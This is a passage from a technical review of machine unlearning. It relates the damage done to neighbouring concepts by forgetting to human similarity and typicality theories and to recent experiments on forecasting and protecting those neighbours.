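This has the same form as a special case of the ratio model, another similarity formula Tversky discusses. In the example above, the robin's features have a total prominence of 10 and the penguin's have 6. Removing robins removes 5/6 of the penguin's total, or 83%, while removing penguins removes 5/10 of the robin's, or 50%. The formula therefore predicts that unlearning a prominent concept damages a less prominent neighbor more than unlearning the neighbor damages the prominent concept.

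Activation overlap gives the opposite order. If the same numbers stood for volumes of activation space, κ would be 5/10 with robins as the target and 5/6 with penguins, so penguins would look like the riskier target. The orders differ because κ divides by the size of the target, while the feature share divides by the size of the neighbor. Dividing by the neighbor seems more appropriate for predicting how much of the neighbor will be lost, and it fits the earlier objection to Wang and colleagues' theorem. Removing each member of a pair in turn would show which measure works better.

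Prominence can differ from typicality, though. Tversky lists intensity, frequency, familiarity, good form and informational content among the causes of prominence, and expects a category's prototype to be generally more prominent than its variants. But penguins are famous, and if a model represents them more richly than robins, the forecast reverses even though the robin is the more typical bird.

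The unequal damage that Bui and colleagues found between image concepts can't support this particular explanation without a measure of each concept's prominence.

### How steeply generalization falls with distance

When people learn something about one item, they extend it to similar items. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that the strength of this generalization falls exponentially with psychological distance:

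g(d) = e^(−kd)

Generalization weakens by the same factor with each equal step away from the original item. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends the evidence from simple stimuli to three sets of natural images, using judgments from 2,406 people in the United States.

Shepard derived the curve from uncertainty about how far a property extends. Suppose someone learns that one berry is poisonous. Other poisonous berries probably lie in some region around it, but the person doesn't know how large the region is or where the known berry falls within it. If berries vary along a single line and the region has length L, the chance that it also includes a berry at distance d from the known one is 1 − d/L, or 0 if d is greater than L. With lengths of 1, 2 and 4 equally likely, the average chance is 0.42 at distance 1, 0.17 at distance 2 and 0.08 at distance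 3. The average comes close to an exponential curve, although no single length gives one.

The squared-similarity rule gives a different shape. For representations of length 1, the cosine is 1 − d²/2, where d is the ordinary distance between them, so damage is proportional to (1 − d²/2)². The table compares this with an exponential curve chosen to match it at a distance of 0.8:

| Distance from the target | Squared similarity | Exponential |
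|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Under the squared rule, unlearning damages the closest neighbors almost as much as the target and distant concepts hardly at all. Under the exponential rule, even close neighbors are damaged noticeably less than the target, but the damage extends further. A test would need to include both near-duplicates of the target and concepts far from it, because concepts at middling distances alone couldn't distinguish the two rules.

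It would also need to fix the measure of distance in advance. In Shepard's work, distance comes from a map built from people's similarity data rather than from physical measurement. If researchers could stretch the distance scale after seeing the results, they could make almost any steadily falling curve look exponential. The RippleBench curves can't show whether the decline is exponential either, because retrieval rank isn't a distance of this kind and the same article is counted at several ranks.

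The theory also predicts that the curve will change as a learner sees more examples. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) applies the idea to a neural network and describes how generalization should move towards the true probability at each location as evidence accumulates. A learner who has seen one poisonous berry can only guess which similar berries are also poisonous. Seeing twenty poisonous berries and twenty safe ones makes the boundary between them much clearer.

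For unlearning, this suggests that a forget set with a single bird should cause damage that declines gradually as concepts become less similar to that bird. A forget set covering many kinds of bird, paired with a retain set covering many similar animals, should damage all birds roughly equally, with a sharp drop at the edge of the category. The analogy is loose because gradient ascent involves no inference about where a category ends. But the prediction is easy to test by varying the number and range of examples while keeping the strength of forgetting the same.

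### Memory as a collection of examples

Rosch and Mervis describe the structure of a category, but they don't say how people use it to classify something new. In exemplar models, people compare a new item with all the examples they remember. Robert Nosofsky's version from 1986 builds on a model by Medin and Schaffer and uses Shepard's exponential curve for the similarity of two examples. The probability that an item belongs to category J is

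P(J) = summed similarity to the examples of J / summed similarity to all examples

*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores the idea that the sum in the numerator also explains typicality. A robin is typical because it is similar to many remembered birds.

Forgetting is simple in such a model, since deleting an example removes one term from the sums. Suppose a robin's summed similarity is 3.0 to remembered birds and 0.3 to everything else. A penguin's is 1.0 and 0.3. Deleting a sparrow removes 0.8 from the robin's bird total and 0.2 from the penguin's:

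| Item | Probability of "bird" before | After deleting the sparrow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 3.0/3.3 = 91% | 2.2/2.5 = 88% | 3 points |
| Penguin | 1.0/1.3 = 77% | 0.8/1.1 = 73% | 4 points |

The robin lost four times as much support as the penguin did, but its score fell less because it had more support left. A forecast based only on similarity to the deleted item would wrongly predict a larger drop for the robin.

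This calculation also corresponds to a reference retrained without the sparrow, since deleting the sparrow from memory leaves the same memory as never storing it. The model therefore predicts the losses that come with correct forgetting, but not the additional damage from a method such as gradient ascent, which changes shared parameters instead of deleting an isolated record.

### Why the closest neighbor can change

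In Nosofsky's model, the distance between two examples depends on how much attention each dimension gets:

d(x, y) = Σ wₖ |xₖ − yₖ|

where wₖ is the weight of dimension k. Suppose a sheep differs from a goat by 0.8 in build and 0.1 in its usual surroundings, while an ibex differs by 0.2 in build and 0.9 in surroundings. With weights of 0.8 on build and 0.2 on surroundings, the ibex is closer to the goat, at 0.34 compared with 0.66. With the weights swapped, the sheep is closer, at 0.24 compared with 0.76.

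People's similarity judgments shift when the context changes. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that people pay more attention to the features that divide the available options into groups.

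A similar effect could explain why UCE damaged sheep so much when it erased goats, while AdvUnlearn did more damage to ibexes. Each method changes the generator in its own way and may act mainly on different features. The retain set might also have an effect like that of Norway and Poland on Austria, by determining which differences the model has to preserve. Nobody has shown this for goats. One way to check would be to measure similarity separately in the components each method changes, and see whether sheep are closer to goats in the components UCE changes and ibexes are closer in those AdvUnlearn changes.

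### Spreading a disease across an island

In 1975, Lance Rips studied how people extend new information from one species to another. He told participants that all members of one species on an island had a new disease, and asked how many of the other species would have it too. They expected the disease to spread more readily from typical species than from atypical ones.

Rips tried to predict people's answers from the typicality of the infected species, its similarity to the other species, and the typicality of the other species. Only the first two mattered. As a result, people were more willing to infer that a disease in robins would spread to penguins than the reverse, even with the similarity between the two held fixed.

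If damage from unlearning follows the same pattern, a forecast should include the target's typicality and its similarity to each neighbor, but could ignore the neighbor's typicality. Under the exemplar model, the neighbor's typicality also matters, because a typical neighbor has more remaining support and should lose less. Comparing typical and atypical neighbors that are equally similar to the same target can distinguish the two accounts.

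However, people in the disease experiment gained a belief, whereas unlearning removes one. The experiment may be a better guide to knowledge editing, in which the model gains a new answer that can spread too far.

### When typical items survive, and when they suffer

In semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, patients tend to retain knowledge of typical items longer than atypical ones. Anna Woollams and colleagues reported in 2008 that patients were better at naming typical objects, and that their wrong answers tended to be more typical than the right ones. A patient might call a zebra a horse. In 2004, Timothy Rogers and colleagues reproduced the main pattern of decline in a neural network by removing more and more of its connections. Features shared by many items survived longer than features that set an item apart.

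Retrieval-induced forgetting shows the opposite pattern. Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork showed in 1994 that practicing the recall of some members of a category makes other members harder to recall later. The effect was largest for strong members, which come to mind easily when people hear the category's name, and very small for weak ones. The usual explanation is that strong members compete with the item a person is trying to recall, so the person has to suppress them.

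Hampton's threshold curve illustrates how both patterns might arise. When every item loses 0.2 of its similarity to the category, as in the earlier table, penguins fall into the borderline region and robins don't. If the damage instead targeted sparrows, so that robins lost 0.35 and penguins only 0.05, acceptance as a bird would fall to 69% for robins but only to 98% for penguins. Diffuse damage mainly affects the acceptance of items that start just above the threshold, whereas the items most affected by targeted damage are those close to the target, which are often typical.

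Unlearning can cause both kinds of damage. A mild removal should mostly harm neighbors of the target, including typical ones. An aggressive removal that disrupts the whole model should do more harm to atypical items and others that the model had barely learned. Bell cote and oboe, which lost accuracy whatever Bui and colleagues erased, look like examples of this, though a concept that the generator draws poorly isn't necessarily atypical. A long run of gradient ascent might produce the first pattern and then the second. Researchers could test this by saving the model at several points and checking whether the most damaged members of a category change from typical to atypical.

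Neither human case closely matches unlearning, because brain disease doesn't target a particular concept and retrieval practice is meant to strengthen some memories, not erase them. Retrieval practice is more like fine-tuning a model on part of the retain set, so the repair step might itself harm neighbors outside that part.

### Whether models share human typicality

Human ratings can forecast the damage only if the model organizes the category much as people do. In 2021, Kanishka Misra, Allyson Ettinger and Julia Taylor Rayz tested whether language models gave higher probabilities to statements about typical members, and whether they more readily extended new information to a whole category when it came from a typical member. On both tests, the models matched people only modestly. Those models are now very old, but in 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues compared newer ones with the classic human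 ratings, including those of McCloskey and Glucksberg. The newer models' representations grouped items into much the same broad categories as people do, but poorly reflected how typical each item was of its category.

That is a reason to be cautious about using people's ratings, but it doesn't rule out the underlying theory, because Tversky's average-similarity formula can be applied to the model's own representations. A penguin could be central among birds in some model, and the theory would then predict that removing penguins from that model is unusually harmful.

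A direct experiment could compare the two versions. Researchers would choose ten birds, remove each in turn to the same degree, and measure the loss on each of the other nine, which gives 90 ordered pairs. They could then fit

damage = a × similarity + b × typicality of the target + c × typicality of the neighbor

once with human ratings and once with averages computed inside the model. The pattern in Rips's study would give a positive b and a c near zero. The exemplar model suggests a negative c, meaning that typical neighbors lose less. Each bird's frequency in the training data would have to be included too, since typical birds may simply be more common in text.

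Some of the data may already exist. Bui and colleagues' 25 image concepts fall into five categories of five, so their results contain 100 ordered pairs of concepts from the same category. Adding typicality ratings for those concepts would take far less work than running a new set of erasures, although the estimates would be rough with only five concepts per category.

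## Other things that decide which concepts suffer

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that unlearning can do more damage to a model's answers about unrelated people if the questions are worded like the forgotten ones. Similarity of meaning alone would not predict this. It suggests, for example, that unlearning J. K. Rowling should damage what a model knows about Mark Twain, another writer, more than what it knows about Nelson Mandela.

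### The wording of the question

Chang and Lee made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn 150 questions about ten famous people, then tested it on three groups of questions that it had answered correctly before unlearning. The first group was about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from a target's page, and the second was about people in the same professions as the targets. The third was about other people but was worded similarly to the forgotten questions. For example, if the forgotten questions include "When was Rowling born?" and "When was Stephen King born?", then "When was Nelson Mandela born?" belongs in the third group.

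To compare wording, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the edits that turn one question into the other:

wording similarity = 1 − number of edits / length of the longer question

For example, turning "When was X born?" into "Where was X born?" takes two edits, and the longer question has 17 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/17, or 0.88. Questions in the third group had to score at least 0.75, and those in the other two groups 0.4 or less.

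Chang and Lee adjusted four unlearning methods to forget the targets to a similar degree. They rated the answers by averaging four measures, including the probability of the correct answer. The average fell by these percentages of its original value:

| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 72 | 74 | 77 |
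| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer a refusal over its old answer. In another check with two settings for each method, the similarly worded questions lost the most in all eight cases, by 3 to 15 points.

The damage was even greater for questions that were both similarly worded and about related people, which suggests that similar wording adds to the effect of similar meaning rather than replacing it. The effect of relatedness alone is hard to estimate because the main comparison includes no questions that are both unrelated to the targets and worded differently.

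Chang and Lee's published scores don't support their claim that the pattern also holds for the invented authors in TOFU. Under gradient ascent, similarly worded questions lost 35% and differently worded questions from the same domain lost 42%. The differently worded questions also lost more under DPO and "I don't know" training, and the two groups lost the same amount under NPO. Each group had only 34 questions, so the TOFU results are weak evidence for or against the pattern.

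The effect may come from what the questions ask rather than from their grammar. Questions of the form "When was X born?" all ask for a date of birth, so a model that learns to withhold one person's date of birth may start withholding everyone's. If so, the damage should persist when the questions are rephrased. Chang and Lee tested this with three paraphrases of each question, and the similarly worded group still lost 2 to 9 points more than a differently worded one, mostly because it started with a higher score. Under gradient ascent, the similarly worded group fell from 0.70 to 0.31 and the other from 0.62 to 0.31.

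Two other parts of their argument are less convincing. They report that similarly worded questions about companies, products and other non-human subjects were damaged more than those about people, although all the targets were people. But the published scores for gradient ascent and NPO are identical to three decimal places in all four non-human categories, which suggests a copying error. They also found that gradients for similarly worded questions grew larger during unlearning. Gradients often grow as a model gets worse at an example, so this may be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

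If wording matters, a similarity measure should compare whole questions as well as topics. The distance between two Wikipedia articles does not reflect the question's wording. CLaRE uses the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, before the model has read the word "born" in "When was Rowling born?" Averaging hidden states over many texts about a concept also blurs differences in wording. Gradients and hidden states computed from the full question could capture these differences, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with syntax similar to the forgotten content aligns with that content in both. Wording may therefore be a rival explanation to similarity of topic more than to similarity inside the model.

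*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast for personal details in Enron emails. The spread of forgetting correlated with the inner product of gradients (0.73) and, less strongly, with the similarity of hidden states (0.36), but had almost no correlation with who had emailed whom (−0.04).

### How the model learned the surviving fact

A model may also learn some facts more firmly than others. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether this affects unlearning. They used facts about invented people, which let them control every sentence that taught the models those facts. They fine-tuned several copies of each model on the same facts and changed only how the text stated them. In one version, each fact appeared in a single sentence, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." In the others, the facts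 to forget, the facts to retain, or both appeared in three paraphrases.

Wu and colleagues then unlearned the target facts with gradient ascent or a task vector. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget set, then subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model. As they strengthened the unlearning, they plotted how much knowledge of the retained facts remained in the model against how much knowledge of the target facts remained. An area of 0.5 under this curve means the model lost both at the same rate, and a larger area means it lost the retained facts more slowly.

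The area was consistently larger when the retained facts had three paraphrases, and smaller when only the forgotten facts did. Paraphrasing all the facts also gave better results than using a single sentence for each. Similarity of meaning can't explain these differences, because every version used the same facts and the same division between forgotten and retained ones.

Three paraphrases also give the model three texts to learn from instead of one, so the benefit could come from repetition rather than variety. Repeating one sentence three times would separate the two explanations. Either explanation suggests that well-known facts should be harder to damage, since they tend to appear often and in many wordings, but the experiment used fine-tuning on invented biographies and didn't test this. In the editing study by Zhang and colleagues, editing popular knowledge caused more errors in connected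 facts, though this doesn't show whether popular facts are themselves easier to damage.

Wu and colleagues also found that facts learned from the same passage are hard to separate. They trained models on short biographies, such as one giving Richard Perry's year of birth, job and wife, then tried to remove one or a few facts from each biography and keep the rest. The area was close to 0.5 in nearly every test, which means the models lost the other facts in the passage about as quickly as the targeted ones. When each fact had its own training text, the area was about 0.6 or higher.

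Removing all the facts in a biography together worked better, as did removing single facts when each had its own sentence within the passage. Removing a person's year of birth may therefore damage knowledge of their job in one model but not in another, depending on how the training text combined the two facts.

A forecast based on topics would miss this link, but one based on the model's representations might detect it. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on paraphrased biographies can store all the facts under the person's name. They didn't check whether facts from the same passage had more similar representations. That check would show whether sharing a passage is a separate risk or one already reflected in the similarity of the facts' representations.

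### When the most similar task is not the worst affected

Research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, has found cases where damage doesn't grow with similarity, although most of the forecasts discussed so far assume that it does.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports two results that seem to conflict. An image classifier trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less of that task when it next learned another pair of objects than when it learned a pair of animals. But when the first task included two animals and two objects, learning a new pair of objects damaged the old object classes more than the animal classes.

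They explain this with a simplified model in which only the final layer changes during the second task. As in the earlier derivation for that layer, training on a new picture changes the output for an old one in proportion to the inner product of the two pictures' activations and to the classifier's error on the new picture.

If the old and new pictures have perpendicular activations, the inner products are zero and the classifier forgets nothing. If the new task is identical to the old one, the inner products are large, but there is almost no error left to correct. Forgetting should therefore be greatest somewhere in between. Suppose the error falls steadily as the overlap rises:

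| Overlap with the old task | Error on the new task | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

This can also reconcile the two results. A classifier trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals very differently, so both second tasks overlap a lot with the first. The less similar task then leaves more error to correct and does more harm. A classifier trained on both animals and objects learns to separate them, which protects the animal classes when it learns new objects.

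To test the explanation, Ramasesh and colleagues blended the pictures and labels of an old task with those of a dissimilar new one. The classifier forgot the most at intermediate blends. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) reports the same pattern in small networks that learn from one artificial "teacher" network and then another, as long as the teachers rely on similar features. The paper also distinguishes similarity in the features from similarity in how a network combines them into an answer. Because the two interact in complicated ways, a single similarity score may not predict forgetting.

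This pattern probably doesn't carry over to gradient ascent or random labeling. In continual learning, a very similar new task does little harm because it calls for the answers the model already gives. Unlearning pushes the model away from its answers on the forget set. Neighbors differ only in how much they overlap with the target, so a near-duplicate should suffer most. The couch experiment fits this, since gradient ascent left the classifier about as inaccurate on retained couches as on deleted ones.

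Evidence on concepts outside the new task also supports this. In another experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a classifier on six categories and then changed which species made up two of them, small and medium mammals. Among the four unchanged categories, performance fell more on large carnivores than on vehicles, food containers or electrical devices. In Dahal and colleagues' language-model results, however, retained facts of intermediate similarity seem to have survived best, the opposite of what Ramasesh and colleagues' explanation would predict.

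Closer neighbors may not suffer more when a method supplies a replacement answer, because the replacement may be correct for some of them. Suppose an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Another landmark with a very similar key receives nearly the whole edit, but if that landmark is in Paris, the edit does no harm. A less similar landmark in Rome receives less of the edit, but the model could still place it in the wrong city. A forecast for these methods therefore needs to compare the neighbor's correct answer with the replacement, as well as the neighbor with the target.

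### Forecasts from past damage

Some concepts are easily damaged whatever the target is. For example, accuracy on bell cotes and oboes fell under every erasure. A record of past updates can show which concepts these are, without any measure of their similarity to the target.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried this with BART0 and FLAN-T5, two older language models. They fine-tuned a model to correct one wrong answer at a time and recorded which of its correct answers to a pool of 3,600 questions became wrong. They then compared several forecasts of the damage from new corrections:

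- The first counted how often past corrections had damaged each question, and flagged those above a threshold.
- Another used the similarity between the model's own final-layer representations, with no training on past damage.
- A third trained a separate model to produce representations whose similarity predicts damage, and combined this with how often past corrections had damaged the question.

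The table gives each forecast's F1 score, which is 100 if it flags all the damaged questions and no others:

| Model and what the correction changed | Count of past damage | Untrained similarity | Trained similarity with past damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, final layer only | 63 | 70 | 79 |
| BART0, all parameters | 56 | 43 | 67 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, final layer only | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all parameters | 48 | 13 | 52 |

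Untrained similarity predicted damage better than the count when only the final layer changed, which is the case where the earlier derivation reduces gradients to representations. It did much worse than the count when all the parameters changed. Training the similarity measure on past damage made it useful again, but mainly for familiar kinds of task. For BART0 on unfamiliar kinds, trained similarity scored 35 alone and 50 when combined with the record of past damage, while the count scored 46.

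In one of their examples, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about types of research made it wrongly decide that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. The two topics have little in common, but the model had barely preferred "duplicates" to "not" before the correction, with scores of −2.23 and −2.30. The correction lowered the first score by 0.40 and the second by 0.26, which reversed their order. A forecast should therefore account for how close the model already is to changing its answer.

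Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, developed the record of past damage into a fuller method. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and measured how much worse each left the model at predicting about 140,000 passages of its original training text. This gives a table with one row per task and one column per passage. The simplest approximation to it is

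damage = harshness of the update × fragility of the passage

With made-up numbers, it works like this:

| | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past update 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Past update 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| New update | 2 (measured) | 4 (predicted) | 8 (predicted) |

If passage B always loses twice as much as passage A, and C four times as much, measuring A after a new update is enough to predict the other two. A table of these losses has rank 1, meaning that each entry is the product of one number for the passage and one for the update. Adding more products of this kind raises the rank and lets the order of the passages, from least to most damaged, depend on the task. In OLMo-7B, for example, pages from the programming site Stack Overflow suffered less from learning to summarize and more from learning certain paraphrasing tasks.

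A single product accounted for more than half of the variation in damage in the OLMo models, and three products accounted for at least 69%. In the smaller OLMo-1B, similarity accounted for almost none of the variation. Jin and Ren compared the damage with shared vocabulary, similarity of representations and the inner product of gradients, and every correlation was below 0.1 in size. Under the first-order rule, the inner product of a passage's gradient with the actual change in the parameters should approximate the damage after a small step, but its correlation with the damage was −0.003.

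This may be partly because they compressed the gradients to save storage and trained for 1,000 steps, far more than the rule covers. The correlations also pool all tasks and passages, and most passages probably weren't closely related to any task. Similarity predicted damage better when Su and colleagues deliberately removed particular texts. Fragility may therefore matter most in updates that don't target particular knowledge, and similarity in those that do.

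Jin and Ren forecast the damage from a new task by measuring it on 30 random examples and estimating the damage to the others from the pattern in past tasks. They compared this with a method that learns from past damage how to compare text embeddings. On familiar kinds of task, the first method had an F1 score of 58 for predicting which of OLMo-7B-Instruct's correct answers would become wrong, compared with 55 for the embedding method and 6 for random guessing. On unfamiliar kinds, both methods scored 43. Combining them beat using either one alone in eight of ten comparisons, so similarity added some information, though most of the gains were small.

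A developer can take the 30 measurements only after applying at least part of the new update. Before that, the developer knows how fragile each passage has been in the past but not how harsh the new update will be. Past fragility is enough to rank the passages if the product of fragility and harshness describes the table well, but not to predict how much each passage will lose.

How well past damage predicts new damage depends on the model and the size of the update. Three products accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% in OLMo2, so the method may be less accurate for current models. In OLMo-7B, increasing the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁶ raised the share from 75% to 96% but also made the model forget much more overall. If unlearning behaves the same way, past damage should predict the effects of aggressive removals better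 than those of mild ones.

Jin and Ren studied ordinary fine-tuning, but Bui and colleagues' image erasures already form a similar table, with a row for each erased concept and a column for each concept that might be damaged. Each entry could be estimated as a number for its row times a number for its column, where the column's number is that concept's fragility. Bell cote and oboe would have high fragility. Checking whether similarity predicts the remaining differences would then show how much of the damage to each concept comes from its closeness to the target.

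## Protecting the concepts a forecast picks out

If similarity predicts which concepts unlearning will damage, protecting the concepts most similar to the unlearned one should prevent more damage than protecting the same number chosen at random. Protection can therefore also test the forecast. A fair test would keep the strength of unlearning and the amount of protection the same in both cases, and would measure damage to neighbors left out of the protection training. Each experiment below meets some of these conditions.

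### A trial step on a copy of the model

Dolgova and Stich find the region at risk with a rehearsal that needs no retrained reference:

1. Sort the retained pictures into bands by their cosine similarity to the average deleted picture.
2. Copy the trained classifier and take one step of gradient ascent on the deleted pictures, changing only the copy.
3. Measure how far the copy's accuracy has fallen in each band.
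4. Treat the bands with the largest drops as the neighborhood at risk.

In the couch experiment, these were the most similar bands. To decide where the neighborhood ends, Dolgova and Stich also trained small classifiers on the closest 100 pictures, the closest 200 and so on up to 2,700, and tested each one on the deleted couches. Accuracy on those couches leveled off at similarity cutoffs between about 0.72 and 0.76. They chose the closest 1,000 pictures and report that a similar cutoff worked for five other classes.

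Recording the loss instead of the accuracy could make the trial more informative. Under the first-order rule derived earlier, a small step raises the loss on each retained example in proportion to the inner product of its gradient with the forget set's gradient. One forward pass per example would therefore give nearly the same ranking as computing a separate gradient for each. The inner product also depends on the gradient's length, so the trial could detect fragile examples that cosine similarity misses. The trial can't forecast the effects of a long run of gradient ascent, which may damage everything.

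### Taking labels from close neighbors

Dolgova and Stich use the neighborhood in Local Teacher Distillation. They train a small classifier, the teacher, on the 1,000 closest retained pictures with their correct labels. The teacher is not trained on the deleted couches, so its predictions for them approximate those of a retrained model. It might rate one deleted couch as 50% couch, 30% bed and 20% chair. The original classifier then trains on these predictions for the deleted pictures and on the correct labels for all the retained ones. This should cause fewer errors on nearby pictures than training with random labels does.

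The whole procedure took about 227 seconds, compared with about 1,560 for retraining. To test whether the teacher needs close neighbors, Dolgova and Stich also trained it on random pictures and on the least similar ones. Accuracies are in percent:

| Teacher's training pictures | Teacher on deleted couches | Unlearned model on deleted couches | On retained couches | On new couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
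| Closest | 47.9 | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |
| Random | 0.3 | 20.0 | 97.6 | 37.6 |
| Farthest | 0.0 | 15.9 | 96.2 | 37.8 |
| None (full retraining) | – | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 |

With close-neighbor pictures, the model's results on the deleted couches were much closer to the retrained model's. Random or distant pictures made it forget far more than retraining would have.

This is weaker evidence for guarding close neighbors than it looks. All three versions trained on every retained picture and differed only in the source of the replacement labels. Accuracy on the retained couches was almost the same whether those labels came from close or random pictures. Average accuracy on new couches was about 5 points higher with close neighbors, but each average varied by 4 to 6 points between runs.

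The number of couches in each training set may also explain much of the gap. With half the class deleted, 250 couches remained among 49,750 pictures. A random 1,000 of these would contain about five couches, while the closest 1,000 may include most of the 250. A teacher that has seen five couches will rarely predict "couch". Training a teacher on 250 couches and 750 random pictures would show whether similarity matters beyond having enough examples of the right class.

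The teacher adds something beyond the neighbors' labels. When Dolgova and Stich built the replacement labels directly from the labels of the closest 1,000 pictures, the unlearned model still recognized 67% of the deleted couches.

### Anchoring the neighbors of a fact

Dahal and colleagues guard neighbors directly. Their method, NEDS (neighborhood-expanded distribution shaping), collects facts near the target in a knowledge graph and keeps the ten most similar in meaning. These serve as anchors, which the model practices while it forgets the target. The loss is

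L = L_NPO(target) + λ Σ wₙ [−log P(aₙ | qₙ)]

The first term is the NPO loss described earlier, which makes the target answer less likely. The second term, weighted by wₙ and λ, rises when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer aₙ to an anchor's question qₙ.

In Mistral-7B, NPO with anchors and NPO alone both removed the target almost completely, and the preservation score was 0.839 with anchors and 0.717 without. In Llama-3-8B, the score was lower with anchors (0.698) than without (0.938), but NPO alone removed much less of the target there.

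Even the Mistral result is hard to attribute to the anchors. The score measures word overlap with the correct answers, and the model scored only 0.653 before unlearning, so both methods appear to have improved knowledge they were meant to leave alone. Training on short, correct answers may have just taught the model the expected format. Dahal and colleagues also trained NEDS at one fifth of NPO's learning rate. The score covers only facts more than three links from the target, so it doesn't show whether the anchored neighborhood was preserved.

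Dahal and colleagues then tested how much the choice of anchors matters. In Llama-3-8B, they replaced a growing share of the anchors with random entities more than five links away:

| Anchors replaced | Distant facts preserved | Target forgotten, direct questions | Target forgotten, multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.062 | 0.223 |
| 30% | 0.908 | 0.071 | 0.199 |
| 50% | 0.901 | 0.065 | 0.223 |
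| 80% | 0.894 | 0.088 | 0.355 |

They present the steady preservation scores as evidence that the method tolerates badly chosen anchors. The scores could equally mean that choosing neighbors carefully is unnecessary. If a mostly random set protects knowledge as well as a carefully chosen one, using a forecast to choose the set adds no protection.

The experiment can't support either conclusion, because the model hardly forgot anything. A forgetting score of 0 means the answers still fully match the correct ones. In the main experiment, the original model scored 0.074 on direct questions, and NEDS raised this to 1.000. In this experiment, the score reached only 0.062 with the intended anchors. When unlearning leaves the target in place, it does little damage for the anchors to prevent. The distant facts are also a poor test of whether close anchors help, since random anchors may resemble those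 facts more than close anchors do. A better experiment would remove the target fully and test close neighbors that were not used as anchors.

Another of their experiments better shows what happens without anchors. On RWKU, the benchmark of facts about real people, they took all the retained data from general tests of knowledge, reasoning and fluency. The model's score fell from 79.6 to 50.9 on the target facts and from 90.7 to 57.7 on neighboring facts, while its factuality score rose slightly and its fluency score barely changed. Training on general material therefore preserved the general scores but not the neighbors. Dahal and colleagues attribute the loss to the neighbors' entanglement with the target, but the retained data included no neighbors, so the experiment doesn't show that anchors would have failed.

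### Practicing close neighbors more often

A more direct test of the forecast comes from *What Should LLMs Forget*, which changes how often the model practices each retained example. It ranks the examples by their distance from the forget set, closest first, and gives each one the weight

w = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / m)

Here m is the number of examples that count as close, and β sets how much extra weight they get. Suppose there are 1,000 retained examples, m is 100 and β is 3. The closest example has a weight of almost 4, the 50th has 2.5, and every example from the 100th onward has 1. The closest 100 examples then get about 22% of the total weight, compared with 10% if all examples were weighted equally.

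The researchers added this weighting to an unlearning method that otherwise sampled the retained examples uniformly, and trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, so lower is better for the target and higher is better for the neighbors:

| Algorithm and sampling | Neighbors | Target, ordinary questions | Target, adversarial prompts |
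|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, uniform | 61.6 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| PPO, weighted | 67.7 | 13.5 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, uniform | 65.3 | 14.0 | 31.5 |
| GRPO, weighted | 71.1 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

Extra training on close examples raised the neighbor score by about 6 points under both algorithms. The model also revealed less of the target than before when asked ordinary questions, so weaker forgetting can't easily explain the gain. This is the best evidence so far that a similarity forecast helps to protect neighbors, although the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between runs.

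The weighting protects the neighbors only partially: the original model scored 87.6 on them, and the weighted versions scored 16 to 20 points lower. Under GRPO, most of the weighting's gain came from repairing damage done by another part of the same method. That part makes the model's predictions about the target less certain, and it had lowered the neighbor score from 70.4 to 65.3.

Adversarial prompts, designed to trick the model into revealing what it has forgotten, recovered more of the target after the weighting, by 5.7 points under PPO and 2.5 under GRPO. The paper also found that putting too much weight on close examples weakened forgetting overall, and that extending the extra weight to too many examples diluted its effect.

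### Searching for the most affected concept

A developer can also look for vulnerable concepts during the removal, as Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) did for image generators in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*. Earlier methods usually protected a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty one, in the hope that this would preserve everything else. But when the researchers erased "garbage truck", the generator got worse at drawing boats, cars and buses, while its output for neutral prompts hardly changed.

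Their method, adversarial preservation, repeats two moves throughout the erasure. It searches a vocabulary for the concept whose output has changed most from the original generator's, then updates the model to reduce

‖n′(target) − n(neutral)‖² + λ ‖n′(c) − n(c)‖²

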